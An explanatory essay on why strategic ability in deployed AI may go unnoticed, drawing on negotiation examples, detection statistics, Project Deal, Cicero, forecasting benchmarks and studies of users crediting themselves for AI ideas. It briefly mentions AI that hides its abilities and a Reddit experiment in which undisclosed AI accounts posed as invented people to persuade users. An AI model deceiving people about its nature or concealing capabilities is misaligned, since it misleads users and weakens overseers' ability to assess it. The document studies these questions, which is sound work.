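# Why strategic ability displayed by deployed AI might go unnoticed or unreported

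## What strategic ability is and how ordinary use might reveal it

Strategic ability is skill at choosing actions over time toward a goal when other agents (people, firms or machines) respond, information is incomplete and results come late. Generals, trade negotiators and people who run businesses against competitors all need it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in such work, sometimes advising their users and sometimes acting for them. Many of these systems are deployed, meaning that they are in real use by customers, the public or the developer's own staff rather than under test. Even if such a system can plan or negotiate unusually well, the public will find out only if someone gives it a task that calls for strategy, sees that the AI made the difference, and says so.

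A supplier negotiation illustrates the definition. Suppose a pasta sauce company buys its jars from a single glassworks, and the contract is up for renewal. An AI might advise the company's purchasing manager or negotiate with the glassworks itself. In either role, it faces a sales manager who adjusts to what the buyer does. If the buyer concedes on price early, the sales manager may ask for another concession. Neither side knows the other's limits. The buyer, for example, cannot see how much spare capacity the glassworks has or how badly it needs the order. A price that looks good in March may also look poor a year later if glass runs short and the glassworks serves its better-paying customers first. An able strategist might spend the first two months getting a quotation from a second glassworks before mentioning price, because the sales manager will hear about the rival quotation.

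Knowledge alone does not produce strategic moves like that. A system may know the going rate for glass and every tactic in the bargaining textbooks and still open with the wrong offer. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a simple example in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new language model and wins every time, because he lets the model go first and sees its throw. When he asked why he was so good at the game, models would suggest that he was reading robot minds. They knew the rules but missed that going first revealed their throw. One of the newer models he tried, OpenAI's o3-mini, could say that he was picking moves to beat it, though it was still confused about the turn-taking.

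Fluent advice is easy to mistake for strategy. If a purchasing manager negotiating with a glassworks asks a language model for help, it can write her a memo on researching alternatives and making a firm opening offer. The memo may be sound, but it would be just as sound for someone buying tyres. Strategy requires choosing what to do with this glassworks this month, and changing the plan if its reply is less friendly than expected.

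Some tasks have answers that can be checked. A computer program passes or fails its tests, and the tests do not change in response to the attempt. The jar contract has no such check, because the only sure way to learn whether bargaining harder would have won a lower price is to have done it. High marks in coding or mathematics may well go along with skill in negotiation, but they do not measure it.

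### Agents, autonomy and delegation

How much of its ability a system can use depends partly on how people set it up. In AI, "agent" has a narrower meaning than the one defined above. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions toward a goal. It can send an email or place an order, while a plain chatbot only produces text. An agent's autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's approval or direction.

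*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an operator, the agent leaves long-term planning to her, even if it could have drawn up a plan itself. When she is a collaborator, they share the planning. When she is a consultant, the agent leads the planning and carries out the work, asking her for preferences and feedback. In the last two roles, she only approves or watches what the agent does.

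The same model could therefore play different roles in the jar contract. When the purchasing manager is the operator, she decides to approach a second glassworks and has the AI draft the letter, whereas when she is an observer, the AI approaches one itself and she finds out afterwards. In the first case, even a model that is a strong strategist produces only a well-written letter, which doesn't show how well it could have planned. A highly autonomous agent may not reveal strategic ability either. Feng and colleagues describe one that runs unsupervised in the background but has only a calculator.

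Delegating to an AI means giving it a task along with the decisions about how to do it, and sometimes about what to do. A user who asks it to write a polite refusal of the supplier's price rise delegates the wording, while one who asks it to secure next year's jars on the best terms available also delegates the strategy.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete unaided at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, its 50% time horizon is eight hours, however fast the model works. Someone has to decide what counts as success, which is simple for software and hard for a negotiation. A long time horizon suggests that a model can keep a large task in order, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle an opponent.

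### The argument from gradual surfacing

One reason to expect that people would soon notice strategic ability is that AI systems improve in small steps, and very large numbers of people use each new version for all sorts of purposes. A weak form should therefore appear in everyday work before a strong form exists. People would remark on it, and developers and governments would have time to respond before it became dangerous.

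The philosopher William MacAskill defended this argument's premise of gradual progress in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the review, which the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, MacAskill sees no good argument for expecting highly discontinuous progress. He faults the book for skipping the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when he thinks people would get a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like and could use AI labour to help make the next generation safe. His argument is about what humanity could learn from weaker systems, and he does not claim that an individual user, such as a purchasing manager, would notice anything.

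OpenAI relies partly on everyday use to learn about its models' risks, alongside its own testing before and after release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explains that it used to picture human-level AI arriving in a single discontinuous moment, so it initially held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It says this gradual progress lets the world meet "incrementally better capabilities" and provides feedback on risks from real use. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a standard, a lack of reports would favour release, whatever the reason for that lack.

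A third version relies on how organisations adopt technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gave it consequential decisions. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once. This argument is persuasive for conspicuous failures but less so for good strategy, because an AI that gets the sauce company a slightly better contract gives nobody a reason to investigate. Since systems that do well in minor settings are given more important work, the same process would promote a capable strategist, perhaps without anyone asking how capable it was.

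Narayanan thinks that getting early warning takes effort. He told Cotra that he expects continuous progress, partly by default and partly because people can choose to structure research to make it continuous. If no early warning came, he said, the most likely reason would be too little of the right kind of measurement. More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society transforms. If so, the public has longer to adjust to AI's effects. But slow adoption also means that a model's abilities can far exceed what people's tasks require, in which case everyday use reveals those abilities late.

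Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the first reply to the argument in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He accepts that skill rises gradually, but points out that a smooth rise in cognitive ability does not always produce a smooth rise in practical power. He imagines someone who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough to make a coup possible. Tests on the general before that day may reveal little about how he will behave after it.

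Chess ratings show how steady improvement can produce uneven changes in results. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a win counting as one and a draw as half. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points every year while a human champion's rating stays the same. When the program is 800 points behind, it scores 1 per cent against the champion. Eight years later it is 400 points behind and scores 9 per cent, which most spectators would still call hopeless. After another eight years it has drawn level and scores 50 per cent, and eight years after that it scores 91 per cent.

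Negotiation plausibly works in a similar way. A sales manager who gets the better of the AI in nearly every exchange could find, a few versions later, that she loses most of them. But the chess example does not show that AI would cross such a threshold without warning. The climb from 9 per cent to 91 takes sixteen years, which is abrupt only if people need longer than that to notice and react. The program's early successes would also be public, because a chess game ends in a result that both players accept. Early successes in procurement are not publicly scored, so how much warning gradual progress gives there depends on whether anyone notices them.

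Whether ordinary use reveals strategic ability also depends on how fast AI improves. In a comment under Bensinger's post, MacAskill wrote that his best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at current rates. A company that reviewed its jar contract twelve months after signing would then be learning about a system three to five years out of date by today's pace.

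In the chess example, the champion never gets better, but business rivals can buy AI too. Narayanan doubts that an ability to run a company successfully makes sense in isolation, since success means having an edge over others, who can use copies of the same system. Cotra agrees that such abilities exist only relative to competitors, but adds that people without AI advice might drop out of the competition, leaving chief executives who are in charge on paper while AI makes the decisions. As everyone acquires the same help, the standard needed to win may keep rising. That makes a sudden upset less likely, and it also makes the AI's skill harder to see. If the glassworks and the sauce company use the same model to negotiate with each other, both may negotiate well and still settle on an unremarkable price.

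### From ability to public knowledge

This section concerns strategic ability that an AI uses openly, while doing what its user asked and mostly to good effect. An AI that deliberately hides its abilities poses a different problem. Even when nothing is hidden, everyday use can serve as a warning only if several people pass on what the AI did. There are five steps between the ability and public knowledge of it, and a different obstacle can block each one.

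| Step | In the jar negotiation | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone delegates a task that needs strategy | The purchasing manager asks the AI to plan the renewal as well as to draft letters | People keep the planning for themselves, or the product leaves it to them |
| The AI uses the ability | The AI proposes getting a rival quotation before any talk of price | The agent has little autonomy or lacks facts about the business, or the case is too simple to need strategy |
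| Someone notices | The manager sees that the plan, and not a fall in glass prices, lowered the cost | Results come late and mix with luck, nobody sees what would have happened without the AI, and users remember its ideas as their own |
| Someone reports | She tells her director, or the company tells the public | Employees may lose credit by admitting to AI help, and companies may lose an advantage by describing it |
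| Others believe the report | Researchers, journalists or officials accept that the AI planned well | The claim resembles advertising, and outsiders cannot read the stored records of what the AI did |

A display of strategic ability becomes public knowledge only if it clears every step, so losing a modest share of displays at each step can mean losing a large share overall. People outside the buyer's side can also help bring a display to light. A sales manager who keeps losing to the same customer has her own reasons to ask what changed, and a developer that studies usage records might spot a pattern across thousands of negotiations that no single buyer could see.

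Ordinary customers may never see some displays of strategic ability. Cotra's main worry is that AI companies will use their systems almost exclusively for further AI research, so that people outside feel the change late and all at once. In that case, the developers' own staff would be the first users to delegate real strategy, and they could notice a great deal without the public hearing about it. Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose that outsiders could see inside those companies and found AI systems handling procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money. He answered that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views, and he backed transparency measures that would let outsiders see such use.

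## Why results alone rarely show who planned well

Suppose the pasta sauce company follows the AI's plan, gets a quote from a second glassworks, and renews its contract at 4% below last year's price. The purchasing manager does not yet know whether the plan was good, because the price might have fallen anyway. Gas for the furnaces may have become cheaper, or its current supplier may have lost another customer in February and needed the order badly enough to cut its price for anyone.

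To credit the AI, she would need to know what would have happened without it, or with a different one. If Y₁ is the price she paid with the AI's advice and Y₀ is the price she would have paid without it, the advice saved her Y₀ − Y₁. The invoice shows only Y₁, and she can't rerun the negotiation without the AI to find Y₀, because the glassworks now knows about the rival quotation and will bargain differently.

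Any substitute for Y₀ introduces its own error. Last year's price reflects last year's glass market, and another food company's price depends on that company's volumes. The manager could compare the negotiations in which she used AI with those in which she did not, but she chose when to use it. If she used it with her most stubborn suppliers, its record would look poor however well it planned. The record will overstate how well the AI plans if the keenest managers in a company are also the first to use it.

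Luck can mislead someone who judges an AI's plan by its result, even if she knows the odds of success without the AI. If a good plan has a 70% chance of success and a bad one has a 30% chance, judging either by a single result will give the wrong answer 30% of the time.

Some of a plan's benefits also appear late. Suppose the AI advised paying slightly more in return for a guaranteed share of the glassworks' output in a shortage. For two years there is no shortage, and the extra money looks wasted. If a shortage then comes and the jars keep arriving, the manager may have changed jobs, and her successor may credit the supplier's reliability rather than the AI's advice.

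### How many decisions it takes to spot a better planner

Repeated results reveal more about skill than a single result, because luck tends to average out. Suppose a company scores each negotiation as a success or failure against a target. Its managers succeed 50% of the time unaided and 60% of the time with AI advice, an improvement most businesses would gladly pay for. How many scored negotiations would the company need to detect it?

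By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding an effect in either direction when the advice does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). If the true success rate is p, the observed success rate over n negotiations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the advice is useless, p is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.5/√n. About 95% of results then fall within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, so the company can claim an improvement only if its share of successes exceeds 50% by more than 0.98/√n. If the advice really lifts the rate to 60%, the standard error is 0.49/√n. To clear the bar four times in five, the true rate must lie 0.84 standard errors above it, a distance of 0.41/√n. The ten-point gap has to cover both distances:

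0.10 = (0.98 + 0.41)/√n, which gives n ≈ 194.

That figure applies only if the company already knows that its unaided success rate is exactly 50%. If it must also measure that rate by leaving some negotiations to unaided managers, chance affects the results of both groups, and the company needs about 390 negotiations in each. The same method gives the number of negotiations needed to detect effects of other sizes.

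| Success rate with AI advice (50% without) | Scored decisions needed, baseline known | Needed in each group, baseline measured |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,565 |
| 60% | 194 | 388 |
| 70% | 47 | 93 |
| 80% | 20 | 39 |

A company with 20 comparable negotiations a year would need almost ten years to reach 194, and it would probably have changed models several times by then. People usually judge on far fewer negotiations. If two managers each complete ten and only one has the advice, the advised manager finishes ahead just 59% of the time and behind 25% of the time, and they tie in the rest.

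These numbers weaken the argument that strategic ability will surface gradually, with people noticing its weak forms first. Detecting those weak forms takes hundreds of scored decisions, whereas an AI that won 80% of evenly matched negotiations would stand out after about 20.

Prices carry more information than a tally of successes and failures. Even so, if prices in comparable negotiations have a standard deviation of 8% and the AI saves 2%, a company needs about 126 negotiations to detect the saving against a known baseline. A large retailer makes that many purchases in a short time, so it could detect the saving if it randomly assigned some buyers to use AI and recorded which ones did.

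### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) supplied the comparison that ordinary users lack. The company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with a $100 budget, to trade personal belongings through AI agents. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in once trading began.

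The researchers ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every participant's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

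Opus, the stronger model, negotiated better terms than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both of those markets with a different model selling each time, and their prices averaged $3.64 higher when Opus was selling. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, controlling for the item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each advantage was roughly an eighth of the mean price of $20.05.

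Participants hardly noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, though deals that were unfair in opposite directions can also average out near the midpoint. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.217 points on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

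The survey also asked people to rank their four sets of purchases and sales. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked the Opus result higher. If they had ranked at random, 17 or more would have favored Opus about 17% of the time (one-sided p = 0.17; Anthropic gives the two-sided figure, 0.345). To pass the usual 5% threshold on the two-sided test, 20 of the 28 would have had to favor Opus.

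But 17 of 28 is also 61%, close to the 60% in the example above. Even if participants preferred the stronger model's results 60% of the time, a survey of 28 people would reach that threshold in only about 15% of attempts. The ranking therefore can't show whether people sensed no difference or had a modest preference that 28 answers were too few to confirm.

Participants had more information than most users will have, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. But they did not know which model had represented them in each market, and they were comparing whole bundles of goods. Each person took part in only about five deals in the real market, and a difference of a couple of dollars per deal is easy to miss when one bundle contains a snowboard and the other does not.

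The researchers knew which model had handled every deal, and in the mixed markets they had assigned the models to people at random. They could follow the same bicycle from one market to another and pool hundreds of sales. Even so, results for single items varied widely. The p-value for the 44 matched items was 0.011, which implies that the price gaps had a standard deviation of about $9. If the gaps roughly followed a bell curve, Haiku matched or beat Opus on about one item in three.

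Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once the researchers accounted for asking prices, the effect of the instruction shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. A seller who saw only the $6 difference might have wrongly credited the instruction.

The study was a pilot among volunteers from a single company, which was testing its own models. Of the 69 volunteers, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. The stakes were low, and colleagues trading household goods have reasons to be polite about a bad price. The price estimates come only from deals that closed, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was also better at finding promising deals. The agents haggled over single sales within a week, which is much simpler than carrying out a plan over months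 with a wary supplier.

### The view from across the table

Even if the sales manager at the glassworks notices that one of her buyers has become harder to beat, she cannot easily tell whether the buyer has started using AI, hired a consultant or had a good year.

Meta's AI agent Cicero put people in a similar position in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. According to Meta AI, Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

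Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, did not tell players which games included their agent, Cicero. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players had tried to find the bot to attack it. The website carried a general notice that it took part in AI research, and the team told everyone afterwards. During the games, no message indicated that a player believed Cicero was an AI. In a chat after one game, a player suggested that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion went no further. The players could see how many territories Cicero held, but they did not identify it as an AI.

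Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later ran 24 games in which the human players knew from the start that they would face a bot. Cicero won 20. The researchers measured how well people identified the bots with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were right with the share of bots the player caught, and equals 1 for perfect identification. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of moves to 0.81 at the end. But Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so if the score measures detection of bots rather than humans, a player who marked every opponent as a bot would have scored about 0.8. The rise during play is better evidence that players recognized the bots than the final score is.

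Even players who had been warned seem to have misread what made Cicero strong. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But an automated check found that Cicero broke its word less often than people did, though about half of the broken promises the check flagged were false alarms. Cicero was also less persuasive than people. It succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to change a person's move, while people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade each other.

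Cicero's strength at Diplomacy lay mainly in choosing moves, though The Washington Post had called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, the researcher Jonathan Gratch had already questioned how much the dialogue contributed to its success. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. Drawing France instead of Russia, a middling country to play, added 2.8. Anyone judging Cicero's diplomacy by the final score would mostly have been measuring which country it drew.

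Judging the moves themselves can also mislead, because good strategy can look like a blunder. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes expert comments on Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for a version of Diplomacy without messages. In one game it moved early into one of Austria's home territories, which players would often take as an act of war. It also often gave up areas that people would consider vital to defend, in order to push into more defensible ones. A purchasing manager who received an equally odd plan might well reject it, and then nobody would learn whether it would have worked.

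The same problem arose outside games in a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit. Over several months, researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some of the accounts posed as invented people, such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, and the moderators told users the following month. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI accounts earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

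The draft also stated that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, but some readers could have had doubts without posting them. Reddit said afterwards that it had detected many of the fake accounts. The deltas had been public all along, as Cicero's territories were, but the accounts weren't labeled as AI, so the deltas looked like the record of some unusually persuasive people.

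### Skill on a public scoreboard

AI ability is easier to see when someone scores every attempt and knows which entrants are machines, as happens in forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus sets questions with definite answers and deadlines, and compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

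Anyone following the results could see the gap between AI and the best human forecasters almost close within about a year. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models still could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when a bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a similar finding from a separate benchmark.

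Even when performance is scored, a close contest takes a long time to settle. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the summer had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about three points. The results were therefore compatible with either team being about six points better per question. People still did better in the individual rankings, where professionals took the top four places.

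Forecasting avoids most of the purchasing manager's problem. All entrants answer the same questions, so their records show how different forecasters perform in the same circumstances. Scott Alexander argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so only a comparison between forecasters reveals skill. But forecasting leaves out the part of strategy that involves an opponent, since a bot's prediction does not affect whether a new law passes.

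A test of research planning comes closer to strategy, because each choice affects what the planner learns next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate AI coder ran. The coder was the same throughout, so differences in results came from planning and chance. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, to work with the same coder and computing limits. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard for comparison.

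The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score, the model needed about 17. The 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide for a test that ran the model six times on each problem, mostly because results differed so much between problems. Transcripts also showed that some models did less than the strongest human experts to avoid mistaking luck for progress. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

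Mathematics needs no such averaging, because a program can check every step of a formal proof and a single correct proof settles the matter.

### Weaker ability or weaker measurement?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Most strategic work is open-ended, so it matters whether AI is worse at such tasks or people are worse at measuring its performance on them.

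*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tried to measure open-ended research directly. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments, and had to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

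The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. But some of the failures do not depend on a grader's taste. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, exceeded strict limits on length, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. In their reviews, other AI systems pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

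The same model, Opus 4.8, had done far better on checkable work. In TasteVal, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human attempts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software around the model and different kinds of problem. Even so, the model probably has a real weakness in judging what to do without a score, since it roughly matched experts when it had a score to improve but left half its budget unused on a paper that its own reviewers rejected.

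Jaffe and Sherburn tested this more directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to experts who could still see their scores fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. In political science, Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) similarly found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

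Measurement is also much weaker for open-ended work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. Experts also differ over which research to attempt. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimates that human researchers agree with its preferred answers 77% of the time, while the best model agreed 60% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 60% from random guessing would take 194 comparisons, more than twice as many as the benchmark has.

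Poor measurement hides some results more than others. One knowledgeable reader can spot a paper that ignores its own negative reviews, and a purchasing manager can spot an AI that insults her supplier. A modest advantage in planning is much easier to miss, because establishing it takes many comparable cases and a fair baseline. Reports on open-ended tasks will therefore tend to be clear about failures and uncertain about successes, even when a model produces both.

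There is fairly good evidence of a gap in ability for the models tested in mid-2026, but little evidence that the gap is growing. TasteVal has scores for 20 models released over three years, whereas the trial of open-ended research covers only two papers from a single summer. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with improved models, which would begin to show whether the gap is growing.

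## Why users credit themselves for an AI's ideas

Suppose the purchasing manager saves 4% on her jars and correctly concludes that the plan, rather than cheaper gas, lowered the price. The AI had suggested getting a quotation from a second glassworks before mentioning price, but she telephoned the glassworks, argued with her own quality department about samples and wrote every email herself. When her director asks six months later how she got the saving, she says she decided to bring in a rival supplier. Some people hide an AI's help, but she believes what she is saying.

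Three processes could lead her to that answer. She may remember the idea but forget where it came from, which is a failure of source memory. She may remember the AI's suggestion but give her own work too much weight, because weeks of phone calls come to mind more easily than a paragraph she read in ten seconds. Or she may be drawn to the explanation that flatters her. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame other causes for failure.

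All three look alike after a success but differ when a plan fails, for instance if the glassworks takes offence at the rival quotation and raises its price. They also differ in how far a saved copy of the conversation would correct the misplaced credit.

| Process | After a good result | After a bad result | What a saved conversation would correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the source | She believes the AI's idea was hers | She blames herself for the AI's idea | Most of the error, if she rereads it |
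| Over-weighting her own effort | She remembers the suggestion but thinks it a small part of the work | She takes too large a share of the blame | Who proposed what, but not how much it mattered |
| Self-serving attribution | She credits her own judgement | She blames the AI or the market | Who proposed what, though she can still dispute why it worked |

### Forgetting where an idea came from

The most direct evidence on forgetting comes from Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*. They gave 184 adults in the United States and Britain eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants entered five ideas per problem, each a few keywords long, and then wrote a sentence developing each of their 40 ideas. They worked with a chatbot on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in a two-by-two design. In some cases the idea and its sentence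 both came from the person, in others both came from work with the AI, and in the rest only one did.

The software only let participants paste the chatbot's text and delete words from it while the chatbot was on, and it blocked all pasting while the chatbot was off. The researchers therefore knew whether each idea and sentence came from the participant or the chatbot.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords and mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, then did the same for the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants were right.

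| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

There were only two possible answers, so a score of 37.7% means that people claimed about 62% of those AI ideas as their own. Random guessing would have scored higher, at about 50%. This case is also the closest to the purchasing manager's, since she took the AI's idea and wrote it up herself.

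Participants also made the opposite error. When the AI wrote up a person's idea, that person later attributed the idea to the AI 36% of the time. Averaged over who wrote the sentence, participants claimed roughly four in ten of the AI's ideas and attributed roughly two in ten of their own to the AI. Participants and the AI each supplied half the ideas, so participants would have claimed about 60% of the total when their true share was 50%. This net bias is much smaller than the 62% figure alone suggests.

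People seem to have judged where an idea came from partly by how the sentence was written. Over half mentioned writing style, such as tone or grammar, as a clue to whether the AI had been involved. If a sentence sounded like something they would write, they may have thought the idea was theirs too.

To separate memory from guesswork, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model in which people who recognise a solution either remember its source or guess. For ideas, they estimated that participants recognised 86% of their solutions and remembered the source of 39% of those. When participants had to guess, they chose "on my own" 57% of the time. For sentences, participants remembered the source of 62% of the solutions they recognised, and when they had to guess, they chose the AI 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that people guess this way because half-forgotten ideas feel like their own thinking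 and fluent sentences feel like a chatbot's work.

When people guess, their bias toward crediting themselves is too small to explain the worst result. If they remember the source of 39% of ideas and guess the other 61%, crediting themselves in 57% of guesses, they should claim about 35% of the AI's ideas (0.61 × 0.57), but they claimed 62% of the ones they had written up. The model uses a single guessing rate regardless of who wrote the sentence, so it averages out the effect of doing the writing, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

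When participants judged the source of AI ideas that they had developed themselves, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and they were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A director who asks the purchasing manager whether she is sure will therefore learn very little if she says yes.

Some of the 62% may reflect a reasonable disagreement about what an idea is. One participant took the keywords "resilient infrastructure" from the chatbot and wrote a sentence about buildings, roads and utilities that could withstand floods and heatwaves. When asked a week later who had the underlying idea, that person could fairly count those details as part of it. The jar contract has the same ambiguity. If the AI suggests "a rival quotation" and the manager works out which glassworks to approach, for which jars and in which month, much of the strategy is hers.

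### Counting one's own effort

A user who remembers exactly where each idea came from can still misjudge how much the AI contributed. When the manager estimates her share of the work, her own actions come to mind first, because she planned them, carried them out and worried about them. The AI's suggestion arrived in seconds, and she saw none of the work behind it. If she treats what comes to mind as a fair sample of what happened, she will overestimate her share.

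The psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly tested this idea in 1979 by asking married couples how far each partner was responsible for various household activities. The partners' claims tended to add up to more than 100%. They over-claimed even for causing arguments, which wouldn't make them look good, so ease of recall explains at least part of the effect better than vanity does.

*Who's driving?* (Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bias among people who use AI in creative work. Anthropic had published interviews that an AI conducted with 125 creative professionals. Some of them described handing over a large part of a project to AI and then insisted that they were fully in charge. The researchers suspected self-deception and tried to measure it in three ways.

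They first extracted short phrases from the interviews, such as "I make decision" or "I use AI", and labelled the common ones as signs of human or AI agency. They then converted a larger set of phrases into vectors, lists of numbers that are closer together when phrases have similar meanings, and measured whether each phrase was closer to the human or the AI examples. With both methods, interviewees' language leaned most toward AI agency when they described their process, and shifted back toward human agency when they said who was driving the creative decisions.

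But interviewees were answering different questions in those two parts of the interview. People will talk about using AI when asked how it fits into their process, and about decisions when asked who makes them. The labelling also counted "I use AI" as a sign of AI agency. So the interviewees' vocabulary could shift in the same way even if they all judged the AI's role perfectly.

For the third method, nine creative professionals from similar fields read the interviews, with the answers about who was in charge removed, and scored the AI's contribution out of 100. The average was 32 for ideation (the path from first concept to finished work) and 24 for authorship. Scores varied widely, and a quarter of the interviews received 40 or more for authorship. Each field had only one rater, and the design rater gave the AI no authorship, reasoning that it cannot legally be an author. The interviewees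 never scored the AI's contribution themselves, so the difference between their view and the raters' cannot be calculated. An average of 32 is also compatible with a person being in charge.

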